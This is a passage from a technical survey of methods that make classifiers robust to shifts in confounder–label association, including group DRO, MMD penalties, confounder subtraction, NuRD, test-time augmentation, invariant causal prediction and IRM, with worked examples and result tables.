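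The likely reason is that these reviews reveal little about gender. A classifier trained to guess it from the text had an F1 score of only 0.64, so there was little bias to remove, and adding gender to the model gave it another way to overfit the training data. It helps to check how well X predicts C before adjusting for C. Landeiro and Culotta suggest adjusting more strongly for confounders that are easier to predict.

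### When C is noisy or has to be predicted

Errors in C weaken the adjustment. They make the recorded C less correlated with Y than the true C is (attenuation bias), so the model gives the confounder columns too little weight. They also make it harder to tell which words are associated with C. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) reports that changing 20% of the gender labels raised the standard deviation of the F1 score across shifts from 0.028 to 0.062.

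That paper deals with training data that contain Y but not C. It assumes that a second dataset contains X and C, perhaps because some users state their gender in their profiles. The method trains a classifier for C on the second dataset and uses its predictions in back-door adjustment, after correcting for their errors.

The simplest correction is to drop examples with uncertain guesses. The remaining guesses are more accurate, but this wastes data. A confidence threshold of 0.9 left only about half the examples.

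The alternative is correlation matching. If $\hat{C}$ is the guess, one first estimates the true correlation as

$$r(Y, C) = r(Y, \hat{C})\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{V_e}{V_C}}$$

$V_e$ is the variance of the errors, which one can measure by cross-validation on the second dataset. $V_C$ is the variance of the guesses minus $V_e$. Suppose C is balanced and 10% of the guesses are wrong at random. Then $V_e$ = 0.09, $V_C$ = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the factor is 1.25. An observed correlation of 0.64 becomes 0.8, which is the true correlation in this case.

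The algorithm then goes through the examples in order of confidence and switches a guess if that brings the guesses' correlation with Y closer to this estimate, stopping when the two are close. According to the paper, it starts with the highest confidence, which corrects likely errors first. That makes sense only if "confidence" means confidence in the alternative value. Back-door adjustment then proceeds as usual.

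On the Twitter location task, the gender classifier had an F1 score of 0.784. Correlation matching raised the location F1 score by 10 to 15 points in the most extreme shifts, close to the result with recorded gender. The table gives the standard deviation of the location score across shifts, so smaller numbers mean a more stable score.

| F1 score for guessing gender | Uncorrected guesses | Dropping uncertain guesses | Correlation matching |
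|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

Landeiro and Culotta conclude that the gender classifier needs an F1 score above about 0.65. The method did less well on the harder task of predicting whether Twitter users smoked. When there was no shift, both this method and back-door adjustment with the recorded gender scored about 5 points below the best alternative.

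The formula also assumes that errors in the guesses are unrelated to Y. If the gender classifier made more mistakes about women in New York than about women in Los Angeles, the estimated correlation could be too high or too low. The second dataset cannot be used to check for this because it does not include Y.

### Penalising dependence on C

A more direct approach is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the predictions depend on C. Veitch and colleagues measure dependence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. If u and u′ are independent draws from P, and v and v′ are independent draws from Q, then

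$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(u, u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v, v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u, v)]$$

The function k measures how similar two values are. Veitch and colleagues use the common Gaussian choice, for which k is 1 when the values are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

For a binary confounder, the marginal penalty compares all predictions for C = 0 with all predictions for C = 1:

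$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid C = 0),\; P(f(X) \mid C = 1)\big)$$

The conditional penalty makes the comparison separately within each label and adds the results:

$$\sum_{y} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid C = 0, Y = y),\; P(f(X) \mid C = 1, Y = y)\big)$$

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times one of the penalties, chosen according to the causal graph. In practice, each update of the network computes the penalty on a minibatch, a small random set of examples.

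The two-signal example shows how much the choice of penalty matters. Suppose the task is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the right one. A classifier that follows A predicts 1 for 80% of cases with Y = 1 and 20% of cases with Y = 0, whatever C is, so its conditional penalty is zero. But because C and Y usually agree, it predicts 1 for 74% of cases with C = 1 and 26% of cases with C = 0. The marginal penalty therefore penalizes this classifier even though it is stable. To reduce that penalty, training has to make the classifier ignore A or lower its score when B suggests that C = 1.

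This may explain Veitch and colleagues' odd result on Amazon reviews, where the marginal penalty made an anti-causal classifier more sensitive to sentiment than it was with no penalty. They measured sensitivity by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones, and vice versa, and checking how much the predicted probability changed.

The main experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model, and values of λ from 0 to 128. For the anti-causal task of predicting the "Clothing" tag, Veitch and colleagues linked sentiment to the label by choosing a subset of reviews. For the causal-direction task of predicting helpfulness, they required different numbers of votes for cheerful and gloomy reviews to count as helpful. This makes sentiment a direct cause of the label instead of giving the two a common cause, but the marginal condition follows from either graph. They then tested each classifier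 at several other rates of agreement between sentiment and label. Accuracy was most stable with the conditional penalty on the first task and with the marginal penalty on the second, though in both cases it was somewhat lower on the training mix.

The strength of the penalty needs to be chosen carefully because a constant prediction incurs no penalty. The estimated penalty can also be very noisy when a group is rare. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land among its 4,795 training images, so a random minibatch of 128 images contains 1.5 of them on average and none 22% of the time. Larger minibatches help, and Veitch and colleagues used 1,024 examples in each. Drawing a fixed number of examples from each group would also help.

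### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_f\; \max_{c, y}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid C = c, Y = y\right]$$

In the two-signal example, following A minimises the worst-group error. A classifier with an error below 20% in every group would also average below 20% on balanced data, and no classifier that uses only A and B can do that.

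Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight for each group and change the weights gradually:

1. Give all groups the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and calculate the loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
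4. Update the network to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

With four groups and η = 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight from 25% to 29%. Groups whose losses stay high keep gaining weight, whereas balancing weights depend only on how common each group is. Training takes about as long as ordinary training.

Group DRO alone does not work for large neural networks. Such a network can fit even the rarest group's training examples almost perfectly, so the worst group's training loss is close to zero and group DRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either with an L2 penalty up to 10,000 times the usual size or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

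| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

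Regularisation made ordinary training less accurate on the rare groups in the bird and face datasets. When a network can't fit every example, minimising the average loss concentrates its errors in the groups with few examples. Group DRO prevents this, but with early stopping it lowers average accuracy by one to three points. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, only early stopping was useful, because a stronger L2 penalty did not help.

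Small groups still overfit more than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $K/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $K$ is a tuned constant. With $K = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group's training loss must fall further before another group becomes the worst. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

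### Whether balancing does as well

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with training that draws equally from every group, which amounts to weighting. After tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% for group DRO and 88.0% for weighting, and on CelebA it was 88.9% for group DRO and 83.3% for weighting. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 77.7%, while weighting reached 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training.

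In theory, the right weights could do as well as group DRO if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. But finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example in which no weights work. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every weighted average leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.

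Idrissi and colleagues tested the simple methods more thoroughly. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also added CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and C is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. Worst-group test accuracies were as follows.

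| Dataset | ERM | Weighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Outside MultiNLI, the differences between the three methods that use C in training were not statistically significant. Subsampling kept less than 5% of the Waterbirds and CelebA images, yet it matched group DRO and took about a seventh of the time per pass through the data.

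Ordinary training also did far better than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, where it reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. The most likely reason is the wider search for settings. That search depends on records of C, since one can't measure worst-group accuracy without them. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. Using C in training had gained at most 7 points on average. If records of C are scarce, it therefore seems best to collect them for the validation set first.

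Weighting also depends more on regularisation than subsampling does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for weighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. Linear models suggest why. If a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, unregularised logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Reweighting the examples does not move this boundary, but removing some of them can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for such maximum-margin classifiers, discarding data to equalise the groups lowers worst-group error under certain conditions when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common. A large group contains more extreme examples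 than a small one, and these can push the boundary into the region where the small group's examples lie.

Simple balancing usually works well, but MultiNLI is the clear exception. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words that serve as the confounder, so a classifier has to learn a lot about the rest of the language anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing gives up too much of that learning to remove a fairly weak association. Subsampling to equal groups would keep about 9,100 of the 206,175 pairs, whereas group DRO can use all of them and increase a group's weight only while its loss is high.

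## Why balanced training data may not be enough

Balancing, back-door adjustment, penalties and group DRO all change how a classifier is trained, but not the inputs it later receives. Chaibub Neto and colleagues argue that changing the training alone is not enough, because a prediction combines the trained weights with a new case's inputs. Even if the weights don't reflect the link between C and Y, the inputs are still affected by C.

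### The argument in a linear model

Suppose Y is the severity of a disease, C is age, and X is a tremor score that both of them raise:

$$X = Y + C + U$$

U is independent noise. All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and r is the covariance between C and Y. Only r differs between places, so $P(X \mid C, Y)$ is fixed. A linear model predicts Y as bX, and its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - bX)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + b^2\,\text{Var}(X) - 2b\,\text{Cov}(X, Y) = 1 + b^2(3 + 2r) - 2b(1 + r)$$

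Training sets b to Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), which is 1/3 in balanced data, where r = 0. In a place with covariance r, the error of this model is then

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{4r}{9}$$

The model trained on balanced data has an error of 0.31 at r = 0.8 and 1.02 at r = −0.8. Predicting the average severity for everybody has an error of 1, so at r = −0.8 the model does slightly worse than that.

No other slope solves the problem. In the formula for the error, r is multiplied by $2b^2 - 2b$, which is zero only if b is 0 or 1. A slope of 0 ignores the tremor score. A slope of 1 predicts that severity equals the tremor score, and its error is the variance of C + U, which is 2 whatever the value of r, twice the error from ignoring the score.

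If we know the patient's age, we can subtract its effect from the score. This leaves Y + U, which doesn't depend on C. The best slope is then 1/2, and the error is 0.5 at every r. The table compares this with other approaches, assuming unlimited training data.

| Approach | Error at r = 0.8 | Error at r = 0 | Error at r = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at r = 0.8, no adjustment | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
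| Train on balanced data | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| Train at r = 0.8, back-door adjustment | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Subtract C's effect in training only | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Subtract C's effect in training and use | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Balancing helps little here because it only lowers the slope from 0.39 to 0.33. Subtracting the effect of age (C) from the training inputs alone does more harm than good, because the model learns a slope of 1/2, which suits Y + U but is too steep for the raw scores used at test time. Subtracting it from both training and test inputs gives a less accurate model than balancing does when r is above 0.375, because age is then useful evidence of severity.

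### Subtracting the effect of C

Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, turns this into a general method for anti-causal tasks:

1. In the training data, regress each input feature on Y and C together.
2. Subtract the estimated effect of C from each training feature.
3. Train the predictor on the adjusted features.
4. For a new case, subtract the same estimated effect, multiplied by the case's own value of C, and then predict.

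Step 1 includes Y so that the estimated effect of C doesn't include any of the effect of Y. In the tremor example, regressing X on C alone at r = 0.8 would give an estimated effect of C of 1.8 instead of 1. Step 4 requires the value of C for the new case, but not its label. It also assumes that C affects the features in the same way in both places.

The method requires only that we know which variables are confounders and have measured all of them. We don't need a full causal graph, because in a linear model the regression accounts for the features' influences on one another, even when these are unknown.

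Pixels rarely depend linearly on C and Y. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) therefore applies the same steps to the features that a trained network computes in its last hidden layer. The network's final step is essentially a logistic regression on these features, so an accurate network must have learnt features with a roughly linear relation to the label. That makes a linear adjustment more plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that C also affects those features linearly.

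### Experiments on the adjustment

In their first simulation, Chaibub Neto and colleagues generated five features that each depended on both C and Y, with effects drawn at random between −1 and 1. They trained on 1,000 examples with a covariance of 0.8 between C and Y, and tested on nine sets of 1,000 examples with covariances from 0.8 down to −0.8. They repeated this 1,000 times. The mean squared error stayed constant across the test sets for the fully adjusted model, but changed for the unadjusted model and for the model with only the training features adjusted.

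The variance of C also rose from 1 to 3 over the nine test sets, which makes the other models look somewhat worse than they would if only the association had changed. In the tremor model, that rise would add 0.22 to the error of balanced training on the last test set, on top of the 0.71 from the change in r.

In a second version, the variance of Y rose from 1 to 3 instead. The error of the fully adjusted model also changed, though less than the errors of the other models. This is expected, because subtracting C does not correct for changes in Y itself. In the tremor model, the adjusted error is (Var(Y) + 1)/4, so it would double from 0.5 to 1.

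Chaibub Neto ran a similar simulation with ten features and included a model trained after removing the association between the confounder C and the label Y, which corresponds to balancing the training data. That model was also less stable than the fully adjusted one.

The derivation above applies only to squared error, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues also simulated a classification task and measured AUROC. C and Y were binary and agreed in 90% of the training data. Across the nine test sets, agreement fell from 90% to 10% in equal steps. Full adjustment again gave more stable performance than no adjustment, adjusting only the training features, or subsampling the training data to equal groups.

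Their test on real data used accelerometer recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. The task was to distinguish people with the disease from people without it, and the confounder was age, grouped into three bands. The features came from a deep network that had placed second in a public competition. For each of 100 random splits, they set aside 900 examples in which the association between age and disease was reversed. The remaining data provided 2,933 training examples and 901 test examples with the original association.

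One study compared full adjustment with matching, an approximate form of inverse probability weighting, adjusting only the training features, and no adjustment. Between the two test sets, AUROC fell least with full adjustment and most with no adjustment. On the test set with the original association, every adjustment lowered AUROC because age helped predict the disease there.

In these comparisons, only the fully adjusted model uses C at test time, so they show that knowing C helps, but not that subtraction is the best way to use it.

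### When balancing is enough

Predictions can stay stable even when the inputs still carry information about C. In the two-signal example, signal B reveals C in both training and testing, but the best classifier for balanced data uses only signal A, so B does not affect its predictions.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, state a general condition under which balancing is enough for anti-causal tasks, given unlimited data from every group. The condition is that some part of the inputs, X\*, is unaffected by C, that Y influences X only through X\*, and that X\* can in principle be recovered from X. The best predictor in balanced data then depends only on X\*. Its risk is the same at every mix of groups with the same $P(Y)$, and no other predictor with constant risk does better.

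The tremor score fails this condition because no part of it is free of age. With several features, the answer depends on how they combine. Suppose feature j is $a_j Y + g_j C$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$. A linear model trained on unlimited balanced data then has an error that does not depend on the covariance between C and Y exactly when

$$\sum_j \frac{a_j\, g_j}{\sigma_j^2} = 0$$

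This holds if each feature responds to Y or C but not both, as in the two-signal example. It can also hold if features respond to both but their responses to C cancel out. For the tremor score alone, the sum is 1.

In the simulations, which have five features and one confounder, some weighted sums of the features cancel C completely, so a useful stable predictor can exist even without C at test time. But training on balanced data won't produce such a sum if a different one is more accurate on that data.

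Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested both situations with handwritten digits. The network had to tell small digits from large ones, and C set the colour of a noisy strip at the top of the image. Colour and digit were separate signals. After training on data in which colour and label were strongly linked, the network classified 71.7% of test images correctly when the link was absent, and 38.0% in its worst group. Balanced training raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%. Schrouff and colleagues could not recover the colour from the balanced network's internal features better than by guessing, which suggests that it had learnt to ignore colour.

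They then mixed the signals by making the strip one colour when C and Y were both 0 and the other colour otherwise. With balanced training, accuracy was 90.3% on the training distribution, 67.2% on test images without the mixing, and zero in the worst group. But this test was harsher than a shift in $P(C, Y)$ alone, because the test images were coloured by a different rule, which also changed $P(X \mid C, Y)$. A network that had seen the rare colour only on small digits would naturally misclassify every large digit that had it.

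Mixing can even be harmless if the colouring rule stays the same. For example, this coloured strip could replace signal B, while signal A still matches Y 80% of the time. The best classifier for balanced data then predicts 0 whenever the rare colour appears and otherwise predicts the value of A. It makes no errors when C and Y are both 0 and is wrong 20% of the time in each of the other three groups. With balanced labels, this classifier is unstable because its overall error varies from 10% to 20% with the mix of groups, but it is never worse than the stable classifier that uses only A.

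Two other experiments by Schrouff and colleagues show limits of balancing that are unrelated to mixed signals. When a second, unbalanced confounder was present, a network trained on balanced data reached 64.7% accuracy on average but 55.5% in its worst group. In a causal-direction task, predicting whether readers found a review helpful, balancing made accuracy much more stable but kept it below 60%. For causal-direction tasks with a common cause, Schrouff and colleagues recommend penalising dependence on C without balancing first, because balancing changes which independences hold in the data.

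### Weighting with an invariance penalty

Weighting is imprecise when some groups are rare, so Makar and colleagues combine balancing weights with an MMD penalty that discourages the network's internal features from differing between C = 0 and C = 1. They calculate both the loss and the penalty on the weighted data.

The weights also matter for the penalty. In the two-signal example, an unweighted marginal penalty would count against a classifier that follows A. In the weighted data, C and Y are unrelated, so the penalty counts only against the use of B.

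For linear models, Makar and colleagues show that the penalty limits how much weight a model can put on the direction in which C shifts the average input. This leaves fewer models to choose from, so training needs less data. The restriction does not introduce bias, because the best stable predictor is among the remaining models. The benefit should be largest when C is easy to see in the input, as when the background fills most of a photograph.

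The penalty for depending on the confounder C can itself overfit, so a model may look independent of C in training when it isn't. One way to choose settings is to discard every model whose penalty on held-out data is significantly above zero, then pick the most accurate of the rest.

The method was tested on chest X-rays, with sex as the confounder. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUROC on the training mix and on a mix in which sex and pneumonia are unrelated, averaged over five runs.

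| Training | Same mix | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with an L2 penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighting, with an L2 penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal MMD penalty, no weighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional MMD penalty, no weighting | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weighting and marginal MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training's low score on its own mix is odd, since it should do best there, and the standard error is large (0.063). Comparing the combined method with weighting alone is more informative. Adding the MMD penalty to weighting raised the score by 0.06 on the shifted mix and lowered it by 0.01 on the original one. But the combined method's score still fell by 0.10 from the original mix to the shifted one, so it was not close to stable.

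On a version of Waterbirds, the combined method again did best when bird and background agreed in 90% of the training images. When the training images were balanced from the start, every method was robust to the shift, but those with the marginal penalty were more accurate. This supports the view that, with balanced data, the penalty mainly makes up for having few training examples.

### Nuisance-randomised training

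In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deal with inputs that mix signals from C and Y. They call C the nuisance and their method nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD). The first step makes C and Y independent, either by weighting the training examples or by generating new ones with a model of $P(X \mid C, Y)$. The second step searches for a summary of the inputs, called a representation r(X), that leaves out the mixed signals.

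Puli and colleagues test for a mixed signal by asking whether knowing C would help to interpret it. If two patients in balanced data have the same tremor score, the older one is probably less ill, because age accounts for more of that patient's tremor. The score therefore fails the test. A representation r(X) passes if, in balanced data, C adds no information about Y once r(X) is known. They call such a representation uncorrelating.

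They prove that predictions from an uncorrelating representation have log loss no higher than predictions from $P(Y)$ alone on every mix. Balanced training on the raw inputs doesn't have this guarantee. They also show that if one uncorrelating representation makes all the others redundant, it is the best of them on every mix. One can find it by choosing the uncorrelating representation that is most informative about $Y$ in balanced data.

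This guarantees a minimum performance but not a constant one. In practice, the algorithm imposes a stricter condition, which is that the pair (Y, r(X)) should be independent of C in balanced data. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(Y \mid r(X))\right] - \lambda\, I\big([Y, r(X)];\, C\big)$$

where both terms refer to the balanced data. I is the mutual information, which is zero only when the pair is independent of C, and a second network estimates it during training. If the penalty reaches zero, r(X) is also independent of C given Y, so the error is stable as long as $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid C, Y)$ are fixed. Every value of C must also be possible with every label. The finished predictor does not need C.

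An example with two features shows what the second step adds. The first feature is Y − C plus noise with variance 9, and the second is Y + C plus noise with variance 0.01. Adding them cancels C. But the best classifier for balanced data gives the second feature more weight because it is much less noisy, so its predictions still depend on C. When Puli and colleagues reversed the association between C and Y at test time, ordinary training was right 39% of the time and NuRD 58%. The best stable linear rule reaches 62%. The best classifier for balanced data would be right about 47% of the time, calculated from the stated distributions, which is worse than guessing.

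They also tested the method on images, in each case reversing a 90% association from training to test. C can be a set of pixels, so they used the image border as C to capture the background in the bird images and the scanner in the X-rays. The table gives test accuracy for the version that weights examples.

| Task | Ordinary training | NuRD | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 75%, the limit for classifiers that ignore colour |
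| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | 90%, a network trained on balanced images |
| Pneumonia, X-rays from two sources | 37% | 61% | None |

The version that generates new images was less reliable and reached only 41% on the X-rays. These comparisons do not separate the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of the weights. The Waterbirds reference is evidence for balancing, because ordinary training on truly balanced images did better than NuRD did on unbalanced ones.

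### Using C at test time

In a clinic, age and sex are usually on record when the classifier makes its prediction, so subtraction is only one option. Puli and colleagues note that, under their theory, it is better to train on balanced data with both X and C as inputs when C is available at test time. For the tremor score, this gives the prediction (X − C)/2, which is identical to the adjusted model's and has an error of 0.5 everywhere. This approach also works when the effect of C is not a simple shift. For example, if age raises the tremor score only in people who have the disease, a single subtraction would be wrong for at least some patients.

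Both approaches depend on C having the same effect on X in the new place. Suppose the effect of age on the tremor score is 1.3 at the new hospital, and the model still subtracts 1. The error then ranges from 0.40 at r = 0.8 to 0.64 at r = −0.8. It is no longer constant, but it still varies much less than with balanced training. Chaibub Neto names linearity as the method's main drawback and mentions an extension to additive models, in which the effect of C can follow a curve.

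For text, it may be possible to change C in the input instead of subtracting its effect. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each text once for every value of C, for example once with men's names and pronouns and once with women's. They then average the classifier's predictions over the versions. The method does not need C to be recorded for new texts, but its users must know what C is and which values it can take, and the rewriting must leave everything else unchanged.

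Under their assumptions, the log-odds for an edited text equal a content term plus a constant that depends on the value of C. Every text is given the same set of C values, so averaging over them with any fixed weights ranks the texts by content alone. The average therefore has the same AUROC as the best stable predictor, although the probabilities may be wrong.

The researchers tested this on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to tell lawyers' biographies from paralegals'. Models trained to predict only the label, on data with a 95% association between gender and occupation, had an average AUROC of 0.378 on data with the reverse association. Equal-weight averaging raised it to 0.945, the same as training on balanced data. In a second task, the models judged solutions to mathematics problems, and the confounder was an opinion about the solution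 that the researchers added to the text. Averaging raised AUROC from 0.077 to 0.676, but balanced training reached 0.791.

This kind of editing requires content that can be separated from C, and the tremor score has none. If the patient's age is also missing, no prediction made from the score can be both stable and useful. The score's distribution depends only on the sum of Y and C, so a rise in age has the same effect as an equal rise in severity. If a prediction's distribution does not change with C for a given Y, it therefore cannot change with Y either. When C, Y and U are normally distributed, only a constant prediction meets this condition. Guessing age from the score doesn't help, because the resulting prediction still depends only on the score. The hospital can either predict the average severity for every patient, with an error of 1, or use the unstable model trained on balanced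 data, which has a lower error as long as r stays above −0.75.

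## Learning from several environments when the confounder is not recorded

Every method so far needs records of C, or at least knowledge of what C is, and a hospital often has neither. Its training data may still come from several environments, such as sites or years, each with its own joint distribution $P(C, Y)$. Relations between the inputs and the label that arise through C will then differ between environments. One can therefore compare environments and keep only the relations that stay the same, even without knowing what C is.

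Pooling data from several environments hides how the link between the confounder and the label varies between them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling cows from camels when cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This difference shows that the link between cows and grass is not fixed, but shuffling the pictures together conceals it. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how a network can reach zero training error on such data by sorting most pictures by their landscape and memorising the few exceptions, so a perfect fit to the pooled data doesn't rule out this shortcut.

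### Comparing two environments

In the two-signal example, signal A matches the label Y 80% of the time, and signal B matches the confounder C 95% of the time. Suppose there are two environments of equal size, and C agrees with Y in 90% of cases in the first and 80% in the second. B then matches Y 86% of the time in the first environment and 77% in the second. In the pooled data, B matches Y 81.5% of the time, slightly more often than A, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way follows B.

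The table gives the probability that Y = 1 for different observations.

| What one observes | 90% agreement | 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| A = 1 | 80% | 80% |
| B = 1 | 86% | 77% |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 96% | 93% |
| A = 1 and B = 0 | 39% | 54% |

Only A gives useful predictions that mean the same thing in both environments. Predictions made without observing anything also mean the same thing in both, but they are identical for every case. When A and B conflict, even the best guess differs between the environments, because B predicts the label better in the first and A does in the second.

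If C agreed with Y in 90% of cases in both environments, each row of the table would have the same number twice. B would pass as easily as A, and no amount of data could separate them. If the environments were nearly equal, separating them would take far more data. A conventional significance test needs about 290 cases from each environment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 86% and 77%. If C agreed with Y in 90% of cases in one environment and 88% in the other, the test would need about 6,100 from each.

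Comparing environments also can't provide information that the inputs lack. In the tremor example, the best slope for predicting severity from the tremor score changes with the covariance between age and severity. If the tremor score is the only input, only a constant prediction stays the same across environments.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison of environments into a statistical procedure. Their aim was to find the direct causes of Y among the inputs. If the environments differ in any way except in how Y comes about from its causes, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same everywhere. The procedure therefore searches for sets of inputs with this property:

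1. Take every subset S of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test at significance level α whether the conditional distribution of Y given the inputs in S is the same in all environments.
3. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
4. Return the inputs that belong to every subset kept.

For linear models, a quick version of the test fits one regression of Y on the inputs in S to the pooled data. It then compares the mean and variance of the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted Y) across environments. A slower version fits the regression to the data from all but one environment and checks how well it predicts the cases from the one left out.

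Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experimental data than in the observational data, so the test rejects the empty set. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity no longer differed significantly between the two datasets. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity. The procedure would return it as a cause unless the test also accepted a subset that excludes it.

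If $S^*$ is the true set of direct causes and $\hat{S}$ is the set that the procedure returns, the guarantee is

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This guarantee holds because the test keeps $S^*$ with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the intersection can't contain anything outside $S^*$. The argument works for any number of subsets and doesn't require knowing what changed between the environments, or whether anything did. If nothing changed, the procedure will usually return the empty set, which contains nothing outside $S^*$.

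The guarantee needs three assumptions:

- The mechanism that produces Y, including its noise, is the same in every environment.
- The inputs include all the direct causes of Y, and no hidden variable influences both Y and those causes.
- The test is valid, which for the two versions above requires a linear relation.

How we divide the data into environments also matters. Dividing patients by year of admission is safe if the year precedes the disease, but dividing them by Y, or by something Y affects, can destroy the invariance we are looking for.

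The second assumption is hard to justify here, since an unrecorded confounder may well influence both the inputs and Y. Peters and colleagues extend the method to some hidden variables by requiring only that the part of Y the inputs don't explain has the same distribution in every environment. But they assume that the hidden variables also have the same distribution in every environment, and a shift in $P(C, Y)$ may violate this.

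In the two-signal example, the procedure accepts the empty set, because Y = 1 in half the cases in both environments, and the set containing only A. These two sets have no inputs in common, so it returns none. If A and B are symptoms of Y, this is the right answer to the causal question, because no input causes Y. It is no use for prediction, though, and the most accurate accepted subset, A, would be a better choice. If A were instead a cause of Y, and A = 1 in 50% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other, the share of cases with Y = 1 would rise from 50% to 62%. With enough data, the test would then reject the empty set, and the procedure would return A.

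The search also takes a lot of computation, because 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or first discarding inputs that don't help to predict Y in the pooled data. Neither remedy helps much with images, because no individual pixel is a signal like A or B. Instead, one has to find a function of many pixels that has the same relation to Y in every environment.

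### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the choice of a subset with the learning of a representation Φ(x), which can be any function of the inputs, such as the last hidden layer of a network. A classifier w then turns the representation into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment:

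$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

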